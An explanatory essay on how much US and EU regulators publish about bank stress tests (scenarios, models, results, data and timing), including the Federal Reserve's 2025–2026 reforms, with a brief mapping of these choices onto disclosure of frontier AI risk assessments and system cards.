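# Publishing bank stress test results, and what it teaches about disclosing frontier AI risk assessments

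## What a bank stress test is and what can be published about it

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. US regulators first ran one on the largest banks in early 2009, during the financial crisis, and Congress made it permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets, most of them every year and some every other year, and uses the results to help decide how much capital each one must hold. Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and several other places now run their own versions, according to *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024) by Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017.

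Because money depends on the test's outcome, regulators have argued since 2009 about how much of the test to publish. Outsiders need some information about the test to check either the banks or the regulator, but a bank that knows the test in detail can prepare for it instead of for a recession.

### Why a bank needs capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and lenders. More capital lets a bank absorb larger losses, as the legal scholar Kathryn Judge notes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. A bank with $100 of loans, $90 of deposits and debt, and $10 of capital can write off $6 of loans and still repay everyone it owes, but it can't if it has to write off $12. Depositors and lenders usually start to leave well before that point, and a bank short of capital cuts back its lending, so regulators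 want banks to come out of a recession able to lend and not merely solvent.

Regulators measure a bank's capital by dividing its common equity tier 1 capital, which is essentially shareholders' equity, by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main US weights as 0% for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans.

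An invented bank, Bank A, has $400 billion of Treasury securities, $600 billion of mortgages and $700 billion of corporate loans, for total assets of $1.7 trillion. Its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, because the Treasuries count for nothing, the mortgages count for half their value and the corporate loans count in full. If it has $120 billion of common equity, its capital ratio is 12%.

Fixed weights are limited because regulators derive them from past losses. As Tarullo points out, the standard weight for a mortgage reflects how mortgages performed over some historical period, but a nationwide fall in house prices could produce much larger losses. Regulators run stress tests to estimate losses from such unusual but plausible events.

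### From scenario to lowest capital ratio

The Federal Reserve begins with a scenario, a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices, share prices and similar variables over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices fall 39% and share prices fall 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve deliberately makes the downturn steeper when the actual economy is strong. Michael Barr, a member of its board, explained in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that in good times borrowers look safer than they are, and that unemployment in the scenario must therefore always peak at 10% or higher.

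The test also uses data from each bank, which reports what it owns and owes on a fixed date. For the 2026 test, that date was the end of 2025. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets the Federal Reserve ask for the size and risk characteristics of a bank's exposures, including how much the value of its trading positions would change with market prices.

The Federal Reserve then feeds the scenario and the data into its supervisory models, which are equations that project losses and income. In 2009 the banks ran their own models and supervisors checked the results. Today the Federal Reserve runs models it developed or selected itself, so the estimate does not depend on a bank's view of its own risks. In the 2026 test, the average projected loss rate was 17.1% on credit cards, 9.0% on commercial and industrial loans and 1.5% on ordinary domestic mortgages, according to the Federal Reserve's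 *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026). The credit card rate ranged from 9.5% at American Express to 22.7% at Goldman Sachs because banks have different cardholders.

At the average rates, Bank A would lose $9 billion on mortgages and $63 billion on corporate loans, or $72 billion in all. The models also project the income a bank continues to earn during a recession. Suppose that by its worst quarter Bank A has taken all of those losses and earned $42 billion. Ignoring tax and dividends, its capital has fallen from $120 billion to $90 billion. If its risk-weighted assets are unchanged, its capital ratio has fallen from 12% to 9%.

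A bank's lowest capital ratio during the test matters more than its final one, because the bank has to get through its worst quarter to reach the end. Across the 32 banks in the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve projected $708 billion of losses and $719 billion of revenue after expenses over nine quarters. These nearly cancel out, but the combined capital ratio still fell from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%. Citigroup's ratio fell from 13.2% to 10.3% and then returned to 13.2%, so comparing only its starting and final ratios would hide the drop. No bank fell below the 4.5% minimum. First Citizens came closest, with a low of 6.7%.

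### The stress capital buffer

The Federal Reserve turns the projected fall into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations comes to this:

*Stress capital buffer = the larger of (a) starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets, and (b) 2.5%*

Bank A plans to pay $6 billion in dividends over the four quarters, which is 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 12% − 9% + 0.6% = 3.6%, which is above the 2.5% floor. The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum that applies to every large bank, so Bank A must hold capital equal to 8.1% of its risk-weighted assets, or $81 billion. If its capital falls below that level, it faces limits on dividends and share repurchases.

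Citigroup's actual buffer is also 3.6%. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a further surcharge of 3.5% and a total requirement of 11.6%. Citigroup has the surcharge because it is one of the eight US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Deutsche Bank's US subsidiary, DB USA, has a buffer of 11.5%, while 14 of the 33 banks on the list are at the floor, two of them only because they are new to the test. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will use the average of a bank's last two tests instead of the latest result.

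### What gaming is worth

Suppose Bank A finds a way to cut its modelled losses by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets. Its lowest ratio rises to 9.5%, its buffer drops to 3.1% and its required capital falls from $81 billion to $76 billion. The bank can pay the $5 billion to its shareholders, or keep it and make roughly $65 billion more in corporate loans.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the bank did it. If Bank A sold its riskiest loans, it would lose less in a real recession, and the lower requirement is deserved. But suppose Bank A learned that the supervisory model assigns a 9% loss rate to most corporate loans and only 4% to one category that is just as risky. It could move $100 billion into that category and save the same $5 billion without becoming any safer. This is gaming, which means improving a test result without reducing the risk the test is meant to measure.

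Barr described how some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and at some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. In an actual downturn, renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive.

The 32 banks tested in 2026 together had about $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so lowering every bank's buffer by half a percentage point would reduce required capital by $63 billion. That is an upper limit, because a bank whose dividends and projected fall in capital ratio already add up to less than 2.5% has the minimum buffer of 2.5%, which a gentler result would not lower.

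### Results, scenarios, models and data

People who call for a more transparent stress test, or warn against one, may have any of four kinds of information in mind.

The results are the projected losses, income and capital ratios. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of them, and the Fed reports them bank by bank. Readers can't tell from the capital ratios alone whether banks have become safer or the test has become easier. For example, the projected fall in the combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the change to higher projected revenue, helped by higher long-term interest rates. It argues that the test counts the income from those rates but misses much of the damage they do to the value of banks' assets. The mix of banks tested also changes from year to year.

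The scenario is the imagined recession used in the test. A bank that has the scenario knows which prices fall in it and by how much, so it can buy protection against exactly those moves.

A regulator can publish anything from a general description of its supervisory models, to typical loss rates for each kind of loan, to the full equations. With the full equations, a bank could calculate its own result and try out changes to its balance sheet until the result improved. An outside economist could use the same equations to find where the regulator underestimates losses.

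Finally, the bank data are the detailed records of loans and trading positions that go into the models. An outsider would need them to reproduce a bank's result from scratch. Publishing them would show competitors the bank's positions and could expose its customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, their confidentiality depends on the exemptions in US freedom of information law, which protect commercial secrets among other things.

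### Before the test or after it

The date of publication can matter as much as the content. A bank that learns the scenario before the day on which the regulator records its balance sheet can game the test by rearranging its holdings. It may even change them back a few weeks later, a practice known as window dressing. A bank that learns the scenario after that day is tested on the positions it had, even if the regulator has not yet run its models.

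The order was reversed in the 2026 test, when the Federal Reserve invited public comment on its proposed scenarios on 24 October 2025, more than two months before the balance sheet date of 31 December. It issued the final scenarios in February 2026 and the results in June. Those results did not change any bank's buffer, because the board had voted in February to leave buffers as they were until 2027. But *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to seek public comment on both scenarios and models every year. To address the timing problem, the Federal Reserve's October 2025 proposal would move the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September and have the scenarios appear by 15 October, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*.

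Waiting until after the test to publish protects the scenario better than the models. Last year's scenario is of limited use to a bank because the Federal Reserve writes a new one each year. Models stay in use longer. Those used in 2026 were largely the same as in 2025, so a bank that had received the equations the day after the 2025 test would have known most of the 2026 test in advance.

### Frontier AI assessments and system cards

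Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar decision about what to publish. A frontier AI assessment is a set of tests and judgments about whether a model could cause or enable catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems. Testers give the model tasks that require the dangerous ability and score its performance. They then compare the score with a threshold above which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer usually runs most of these tests itself, sometimes with help from outside testers, whereas the Federal Reserve designs and scores the banks' stress test. When the developer releases the model, it normally publishes a system card, a report that describes the tests, their results and the safeguards in place.

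Each of the four kinds of information about a stress test has a counterpart in an AI risk assessment. The findings, such as a conclusion that a model gives no serious help to someone trying to build a bomb, correspond to a bank's results. The test tasks correspond to the scenario, because they are the situations the testers give the model. The scoring methods and thresholds correspond to the supervisory model, because they turn raw performance into a judgment about risk. The evidence behind the findings corresponds to the bank data, and consists of transcripts of what the model wrote, records of what it did with its tools, and notes from the experts who graded it.

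## What the Federal Reserve and the European Banking Authority publish

The Federal Reserve has long published each bank's results and the scenario behind them, but it described its supervisory models only in outline until October 2025, when it released their equations. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates Europe's stress test, publishes detailed figures on each bank and the rules that banks must follow, but the banks calculate most of their losses with private models.

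### US disclosure up to 2020

After the first test in 2009, the Fed published estimated losses for each of the 19 banks it had examined. It now releases each bank's results every June.

The Fed also has to give banks the scenario by 15 February each year. It tested banks on their holdings as of 31 December, so they learned the details about six weeks too late to rearrange those holdings. They could still guess the scenario's general shape. In 2013 the Fed explained how it writes a scenario, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). It chooses a path for unemployment first and then sets the other variables to move as they usually have in US recessions since the Second World War. In 2019 it added a formula for house prices, based on how high they are relative to incomes.

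The Fed was slower to describe its models. Until 2019 it covered them in an appendix to the annual results. In its notice on model disclosure, the Fed acknowledged that some people it consulted wanted more detail, especially about changes from one year to the next, while others warned that banks could reverse-engineer the test. As a compromise, it began publishing fuller descriptions of each model's structure in 2019, along with a list of the most important variables and the loss rates its models produced for groups of loans, some of them hypothetical. The Federal Reserve (2019) said the changes would improve public understanding while preserving its ability to test banks independently.

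A bank could learn from these documents that a borrower's credit score and the unemployment rate both affected projected credit card losses, for example, but it could not calculate its own result because it did not have the full equations or the numbers in them. This mattered more to large banks from 2020, when the Fed introduced the stress capital buffer, which tied each large bank's capital requirement to its projected losses.

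### The lawsuit of December 2024

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on major changes to its stress test. It promised more transparency and steadier capital requirements (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024).

The next day the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, which represent large US banks, sued the Fed in federal court in Ohio together with several business groups. The plaintiffs argued that the models and scenarios work as rules because they determine how much capital a bank must hold. They said the Fed therefore had to put them through notice and comment, the procedure in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and answers public comments before adopting it.

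Although Hintze (2026) wrote that the lawsuit spurred the Fed's later proposals, the suit can't be the whole explanation, because the Fed had announced its plans a day before the groups sued. But the Fed gave changes in administrative law as its reason for acting, which suggests it already doubted whether a court would uphold its old procedure.

In April 2025 the Fed proposed to make the requirements steadier by basing each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results, and to give banks longer to adjust by having new buffers take effect on 1 January instead of 1 October (Federal Reserve, 2025). It left the models and scenarios for a second package in the autumn.

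### The October 2025 proposal

On 24 October 2025 the Fed published two proposals, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarised. One covered the scenarios for the 2026 test, and the other covered the models and the rules for publishing and changing them.

With the second proposal, the Fed posted documentation for all 21 models in the test. Some project losses on loans, some losses on trading and securities, and some income and expenses. The rest combine these projections into a capital ratio. For each model, the Fed gave the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and known weaknesses, as well as the reasons for its choices and the alternatives it considered.

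The loan models show what the coefficients add. For most kinds of loan, the Fed projects losses in each quarter with this formula:

*Projected loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost after a default × balance owed at default*

Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans with a 3% probability of default in some quarter, and it would lose 40% of the balance on any loan that defaulted. The projected loss for that quarter is $1.2 million. The 3% comes from another equation, with coefficients for unemployment, house prices and the features of the loan. A bank knew from the 2019 descriptions which features mattered, but with the coefficients it can calculate how much each one matters, and therefore how much capital a planned loan will require.

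The Fed still kept some things back. It did not publish the results of its internal checks on the models, though it asked whether it should. It publishes 28 variables for the scenario, but not several others that it derives from them, such as the growth rate of Mexico's economy. It also proposed to give each bank extra information about its own result, such as its capital ratio in every quarter of the test, without publishing those figures, because competitors could learn something sensitive from them.

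The proposal also included changes to the models. The Fed estimated that these changes, with a redesigned market shock, would have raised the banks' combined capital ratio under stress by an average of 0.29 percentage points in the 2024 and 2025 tests. Buffers would have fallen by about 0.23 points, or roughly 2.2% of required capital. That is less than the rise in the ratio, probably because of the 2.5% floor.

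### Which model changes need public comment

Under the proposal, the Fed must ask for comment before it makes a "material" change to a model, and must answer the substantive comments before using the new version. A change is material if the Fed estimates that it would do either of the following:

- move any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.20 percentage points
- move the banks' projected ratios by at least 0.10 percentage points on average, counting rises and falls alike

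For Bank A, the invented bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, 0.20 points is $2 billion of capital. That threshold is lower than the one in the Fed's internal policy, under which the Fed treated a change as highly material at 0.50 points.

However, the Fed would measure each change separately. If two changes each lowered Bank A's ratio by 0.15 points and barely affected other banks, neither would require public comment, although together they would cost Bank A $3 billion of capital. The Fed asked the public whether it should add such changes together. It also excluded routine updates that add a new year of data to an unchanged model, even though these can alter the model's coefficients.

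The thresholds also limit how quickly the Fed can fix a model. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hotels were emptier than at any time in the data behind the commercial property model, and the Fed adjusted the model partway through the test to get sensible losses. Under the proposal, it could still make a small correction like this and publish it afterwards, but a correction above either threshold would have to wait for public comment and might miss that year's test.

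### The 2026 scenarios and the freeze on buffers

The Fed took public comment on its 2026 scenarios before it had finished writing the rule. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the final scenarios, issued on 4 February 2026, were close to those proposed in October 2025. The Fed replaced its estimates of economic conditions at the end of 2025 with actual figures, which shifted the paths of the variables. According to PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026), it also made some of the assumed moves in commodity prices, including oil, less severe and changed how the market shock treats certain mortgage-backed securities.

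Outsiders can check these differences themselves. *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* indexes everything the Federal Reserve released for the test. It lists the proposed and final data files next to each other, along with a document replying to comments.

The Fed froze buffers until 2027 so that it could recalculate them using models that took account of public comments (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would let the Fed correct any faults that commenters found. Because of the freeze, the June 2026 results did not change buffers, though they showed the smallest combined fall in capital since the Fed reformed the test in 2020 (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

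### The final rule of 30 September 2026

The Fed adopted two final rules on 30 September 2026, with only Barr voting against. The first requires the Fed to invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on material model changes. That rule also updates the framework for writing scenarios, changes the test's calendar and sets the models the Fed will use in 2027, according to *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. The second rule introduces the two-year average.

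Both rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The main change is to the global market shock, a set of sudden moves in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates and other market prices. The Fed applies it to banks with large trading businesses on top of the recession. Until now it has used one market shock a year. Under the final rule it will use two, and each bank's result will include whichever causes it the larger loss.

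Suppose a bank's trading positions would lose $6 billion in the first market shock and $4 billion in the second. The Fed counts the larger loss, $6 billion. If the bank buys protection that cuts its loss in the first shock to $2 billion but does nothing in the second, the Fed counts the $4 billion loss from the second shock instead. The bank's test result improves by only $2 billion, even though its loss in the first shock fell by $4 billion.

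In October 2025 the Fed asked whether it should use more than one set of market shocks, but did not propose doing so. Twelve days before the vote, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman had highlighted two new provisions based on public comments. The second market shock is probably one of them.

The two-year average starts in 2028 and applies only to banks that took the test in both years. The Fed chose 2028 so that every result in the average would come from models it had opened to comment, and the 2027 test will be the first to use such models.

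Averaging spreads a change in results over two years. Suppose the projected fall in Bank A's capital ratio rises from 3 percentage points to 4 and stays there. Without averaging, its buffer would jump from 3.6% to 4.6% and it would need another $10 billion of capital at once. With averaging, the buffer rises to 4.1% in the first year and 4.6% in the second, so the bank needs another $5 billion each year. The Fed expects the reforms as a whole to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half, with little effect on their overall level.

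Alongside the final rules, the Fed asked for comments on a new model for projecting noninterest income, which includes fees and other revenue that doesn't come from interest. It wants the model to reflect the different ways banks earn this money. Comments are due 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

### The yearly calendar and the balance sheet date

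The table applies the dates in the Fed's 2025 proposals to the test that it will run in 2028.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | The Fed picks a day in this period and applies the market shock to trading positions held on that day |
| 30 September 2027 | Balance sheet date for everything else |
| By 15 October 2027 | The Fed proposes scenarios, takes comments for at least 30 days and tells banks which day it picked for the market shock |
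| By 15 February 2028 | The Fed publishes the final scenarios; details of the market shock may follow by 1 March |
| By 15 May 2028 | The Fed publishes full documentation of the models |
| By 30 June 2028 | The Fed publishes the results |
| 1 January 2029 | New buffers take effect |

The Fed proposed moving the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, citing the risk of window dressing. If it had kept the old date and published proposed scenarios in mid-October, banks would have had about eleven weeks to make their balance sheets look safer for the test.

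With the earlier date, a bank that reads the scenario in October can no longer change the loans, securities and capital that go into that year's test. If it then sells a risky loan, the Fed will still project losses on that loan. The bank also cannot adjust its trading positions, because the day for the market shock has passed too. The Fed has long picked a different day for the shock each year and told banks about two weeks afterwards, to discourage them from taking temporary positions. The proposal widens the range of possible days to a full year.

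The bank can still influence the outcome. It can argue in its comments for a milder scenario, and it can plan smaller dividends, since planned dividends count towards the buffer. The earlier date stops it from reacting to the published scenario, but it can still prepare before 30 September if it predicts the scenario well. The Fed's proposal included formulas for more of the variables, and the Fed acknowledged that banks could use these to anticipate how the variables would move.

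The earlier date also means that the results published in late June will describe balance sheets that are almost nine months old instead of six. The Fed pointed out this drawback and asked whether the benefit of commenting on scenarios before the balance sheet date might justify keeping 31 December. It had already used a September date for the 2015 test, which took balance sheets from 30 September 2014, and it published the scenarios for that test on 23 October.

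The final rule probably kept the 30 September date. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the rule changes the calendar, and 鲍 reports that it is largely the same as the proposal, which would be an odd description if the Fed had dropped the new date. Neither report gives the final dates or the Fed's reason for them, so the table and explanation above are based on the proposals.

### The European system

The EBA coordinates a stress test of the EU's largest banks, usually every two years. The latest took place in 2025 and the next is due in 2027. The banks make most of the projections themselves, using their own models and a common method that the EBA publishes, and supervisors check the figures. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

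The common European method limits what banks can assume. A bank must treat its balance sheet as fixed for three years and replace any repaid loan with a similar one, so it can't improve its result by planning to lend less in the recession. The Fed makes a similar assumption in its own models. The European method also sets caps and floors on some kinds of income and loss. Within these limits, a bank uses its own models to estimate how many borrowers will default and how much it will lose on them.

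Since a bank benefits from projecting small losses, supervisors compare its figures with those of similar banks and with the output of their own models. Over several rounds, they send back projections that look too favourable, and the bank has to change or justify them. In 2025 the EBA also took some of this work away from banks by introducing central projections of net interest income, which is what a bank earns on loans minus what it pays on deposits and debt.

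The EBA publishes this material in a different order from the Fed. For the 2025 test, it released a draft of the method in July 2024 and the final version in November. The balance sheet date was 31 December 2024. The EBA published the scenario on 20 January 2025 and the results on 1 August. Banks therefore knew the method before the balance sheet date, but saw the scenario only after it.

The 2025 test covered 64 banks with about three quarters of the EU banking sector's assets. In the scenario, the EU economy shrank by 6.3% over three years. The banks projected combined losses of €547 billion, and their overall capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%. The ratio fell by only 1.6 points in the Fed's 2026 test, but the two tests differed in scenario, length and methods, so the larger fall does not show that European banks were weaker.

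The EBA releases far more data about each bank than the Fed does. Its files break down a bank's loans by country and type of borrower, with the amounts already in default and the projected losses, and they list its holdings of government bonds by country. In 2014 the EBA put the total at up to 12,000 figures per bank. An analyst who thinks a bank has been too optimistic about its Spanish mortgages can look up how many it has and apply a higher loss rate, but can't see the model that produced the bank's own rate. In the US, an analyst can now read the Fed's mortgage model line by line, but has no access to the loan records that go into it.

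The results also have different consequences in Europe, where the test has no pass mark. The ECB uses the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio as a starting point for its guidance, which is the capital it expects the bank to hold on top of its binding requirements. A US bank that dips into its stress capital buffer automatically faces limits on dividends, but a European bank that falls short of its guidance does not. The Fed publishes every bank's buffer, while the ECB does not normally publish the guidance for individual banks.

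| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Results** | Losses, income and capital ratios for each bank, usually every year; each bank's buffer is public | Losses, income and capital ratios for each bank, usually every two years; each bank's capital guidance is normally private |
| **Scenarios** | Proposed for public comment every year, then published in final form; under the 2025 proposal, both steps come after the balance sheet date | Published when the test starts, after the balance sheet date |
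| **Models** | The Fed's own models, with equations and coefficients published; public comment on material changes | Common method published in advance; banks' own models private |
| **Data** | Summary figures for each bank; loan and trading records confidential | Detailed figures for each bank by country and type of borrower; individual loan records confidential |

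## The case for publishing the models and scenarios

Most of the people who want the Fed to publish its models and scenarios either represent banks or sit on the Fed's board. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the September 2026 rules in a joint statement. They expect public participation to make the test more accurate and to help banks plan their capital. Fed governors Bowman and Christopher Waller made a similar case.

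Two earlier documents give the arguments in most detail. Francisco Covas, the Bank Policy Institute's head of research, told a House subcommittee about the banks' complaints in *Testimony of Francisco Covas* (2024). Randall Guynn, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, went further, arguing in *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (2019) that the Fed should publish nearly everything.

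### A test that works as a rule

Since 2020, the Fed has been able to raise a bank's required capital by billions of dollars by changing one of its equations, just as it could by amending a written regulation. Covas argued that the Fed therefore broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to seek public comment on new rules, by changing its models every year without doing so.

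He also accused the Fed of departing from its published standard for scenarios, under which conditions should be typical of US recessions since the Second World War. In the 2024 scenario, house prices fell by more than 15% in the first quarter alone, much faster than in the 2007–2009 crisis. If the Fed had published a draft, banks could have objected before it used the scenario to set their capital requirements.

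Voters can't remove Fed officials, so Guynn thinks those officials owe the public even more openness than elected politicians do. He would allow secrecy only to prevent a serious, specific and immediate harm, such as a financial panic, or to encourage banks to share confidential information. Even then, the Fed would have to show that no narrower remedy would work.

Bowman treats publication as a matter of due process. A bank that can't see the Fed's equations has little chance of showing that one is wrong. In her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), she complained that the Fed had known for years that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, but had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Covas counted eight banks that had asked the Fed to reconsider their buffers since 2020, and none had won a meaningful change.

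No court had yet ruled on the legal claim when the Fed promised to publish. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), the two sides jointly asked the court to pause the lawsuit while the Fed carried out its promises.

The legal argument also depends on the test being used to set required capital. PwC reports that Barr proposed ending that use. The Fed would set standard buffers by ordinary regulation and could add to them for particular banks. It could then keep its models private without using them as unpublished rules. So the legal argument shows at most that a regulator who wants a secret test has to stop using it to set capital automatically. It does not show that a published test measures risk better.

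### Errors that outsiders can find

Waller said in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that public feedback would let the Fed improve its models and scenarios. Covas gave several examples of what he thought needed improving, and the clearest is about banks' running costs.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Fed bought large amounts of bonds, which greatly increased banks' deposits at the Fed, known as reserves. Reserves cost almost nothing to hold. But the Fed's model assumed that a bank's expenses rise in proportion to its total assets, so it projected higher expenses for banks just because they had received more reserves.

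Suppose Bank A has $1.7 trillion of assets and annual expenses of 2% of that, or $34 billion. If it then receives $200 billion of reserves, the model projects expenses of $38 billion a year, although the bank's actual costs barely change. The extra $4 billion is 0.4% of Bank A's risk-weighted assets, which stay the same because reserves have a risk weight of zero. Some of the Fed's revenue projections also rose with total assets, but Covas found that the effect on expenses was larger.

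Covas's team found this problem without the Fed's equations. They built a rough copy of the expense model from the Fed's published descriptions and compared its forecasts with banks' actual expenses. The copy tracked the first drop in expenses relative to assets, then overestimated expenses for the rest of the nine quarters.

They got less far with loan losses. The Fed projected higher losses than the banks did on every kind of loan except credit cards. Covas suspected that the Fed was overestimating the share of a loan that a bank loses after a default. That would explain the exception, because lenders lose nearly the whole balance when a credit card borrower defaults, which leaves little room to overestimate. He couldn't check his suspicion because the Fed did not publish that share separately from the probability of default. The gap alone doesn't show who was right, since banks benefit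 from projecting small losses. But an economist who has the equations can compare the Fed's assumed share with what lenders actually recovered.

The Fed was even less open about operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud, cyberattacks and lawsuits. In the 2023 test it projected $185 billion of these losses, about a quarter of the total. According to Covas, it did not tell each bank its share.

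The Fed has made changes after hearing from outsiders. In 2024 Covas suggested that it use more than one market shock, and in September 2026 it adopted a second one. The second shock can raise a bank's projected trading loss but can't lower it, because the Fed will count only the larger of the two losses.

Other changes made the test milder. After taking comments on the 2026 scenarios, the Fed softened some commodity price moves and reduced those for agency pass-through securities, a common type of mortgage bond, as FindKnowDo reported.

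Some corrections came before the Fed published its equations. The Fed cites Goldman Sachs's successful 2024 appeal over the revenue model as an example of useful feedback under the old system. In *Welcome Remarks* (2025), eight days before the Fed released the full documentation, Bowman announced planned changes to the models for revenue, credit losses and operational risk, all of which Covas had criticised. Partial disclosure was enough for outsiders to get some errors fixed. Full disclosure should let them find more errors and show the Fed exactly which assumptions are wrong.

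Commenters may not report errors in both directions. The Fed received only five comments on its proposed 2026 scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. SIFMA's *Federal Reserve Stress Test Proposal (Joint Trades)* (2026) records that the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and four other business groups sent a joint letter with recommendations for individual models. Banks have the staff and the loan data to check the 21 models, but a bank has no reason to tell the Fed about a model that underestimates its losses. If banks do most of the checking, the Fed will hear mainly about errors that make capital requirements too high.

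Covas expects academics and other experts to find the errors that banks would rather leave alone. The Levy Economics Institute, for example, complained that the test misses much of the damage from higher interest rates. Private review can also overlook such errors. Covas quotes an academic who had served on the council that reviews the Fed's models and recalled that it had never discussed the interest rate and run risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

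### Swings in capital requirements

Covas showed that buffers could change a lot from year to year. One large US bank had a buffer of 5.6% in 2020, 2.5% in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and 4.8% in 2023. For a bank that size, a drop from 5.6% to 2.5% would free $31 billion of capital, and a rise back to 4.8% would tie up $23 billion again. The US subsidiary of a foreign bank went from 7.8% in 2020 to 4.5% in 2021 and 9.8% in 2023. Banks had only about three months after learning their results to meet the new requirement.

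Covas argues that this uncertainty reduces lending because banks hold extra capital in case their requirement rises and put off loans they can't easily undo. For the second point he relies on a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke, which showed that a firm facing uncertainty may do better to delay an investment that is costly to reverse, even if it looks profitable on average.

Suppose the foreign bank's subsidiary is considering a five-year, $100 million corporate loan. The loan would earn $1.2 million a year after all costs except the cost of capital, and shareholders want a 10% return on the capital behind it. The next test is equally likely to set the buffer at 4.5% or 9.8%, and for simplicity the buffer then stays there. With the 4.5% minimum added, the loan needs either $9 million or $14.3 million of capital.

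With the lower buffer, the capital costs $0.9 million a year and the bank gains $300,000. With the higher buffer, the capital costs $1.43 million and the bank loses $230,000. If the bank lends now, it gains $35,000 a year on average, or $175,000 over five years. If it waits a year for the result, it can choose to lend only if the buffer is low, which gives it a 50% chance of earning $300,000 a year for the remaining four years. That is worth $600,000 on average, so the bank waits, and the borrower goes without the loan for at least a year.

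The bank would have less reason to wait if it could calculate its next buffer from published models and scenarios. For example, the 2023 increase at the foreign bank's subsidiary coincided with a change in how the Fed modelled such subsidiaries' revenue, but Covas could not tell whether that change was the main cause. Under the new rules, the Fed would have to publish a change of that size and take comments on it before using it.

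But Covas's figures don't show whether banks predicted the changes in their buffers. The economist Mark Flannery, who opposed further disclosure, argued in 2019 that banks were already fairly good at predicting their required capital. If he is right, publishing the models will do less for lending than Covas expects. Guynn did not dispute Flannery's claim in his reply, but argued that Flannery had left out the benefits to everyone else, including academics, Congress and the Fed.

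Covas also cites research that links stress tests to less lending, especially to small businesses. Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that the banks most affected by the tests charged small businesses more and moved towards safer loans. Such studies measure the effect of the tests as a whole, and a bank may lend less because a test is severe, whether or not it is secret. Covas acknowledges that the research mostly concerns severity, but argues that secrecy and severity are hard to separate.

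The Fed can also reduce swings in banks' capital requirements without revealing anything, for example by averaging two years of results. Publishing the models instead helps banks anticipate those swings. Bowman herself treated volatility and secrecy as separate problems in a 2024 speech, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

### What investors can learn from the models

Bowman expects publication to strengthen market discipline, the pressure that investors and creditors put on a bank when they learn about its risks. Covas adds that investors who can't predict a bank's capital requirement demand a higher return for holding its shares. The bank passes that cost on to borrowers, and in a crisis it may struggle to raise new capital.

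An investor could use the models to interpret published results. For example, the Fed projected a much higher credit card loss rate for Goldman Sachs than for American Express in 2026. With the card model, an investor can work out how large a difference in borrowers' credit scores would produce that gap, and judge whether a difference that large is plausible. The investor still can't check the answer against the banks' confidential loan records.

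There is less evidence for this argument than for the argument about errors. The Federal Reserve cites studies that found bank share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt against default moved after it released test results. These studies suggest that investors care about the results, but they don't suggest that investors would use the models' equations. The Fed also cites Kok and colleagues (2023), who studied the European test and attribute banks' reduced risk-taking more to pressure from supervisors than to disclosure.

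### Gaming or compliance

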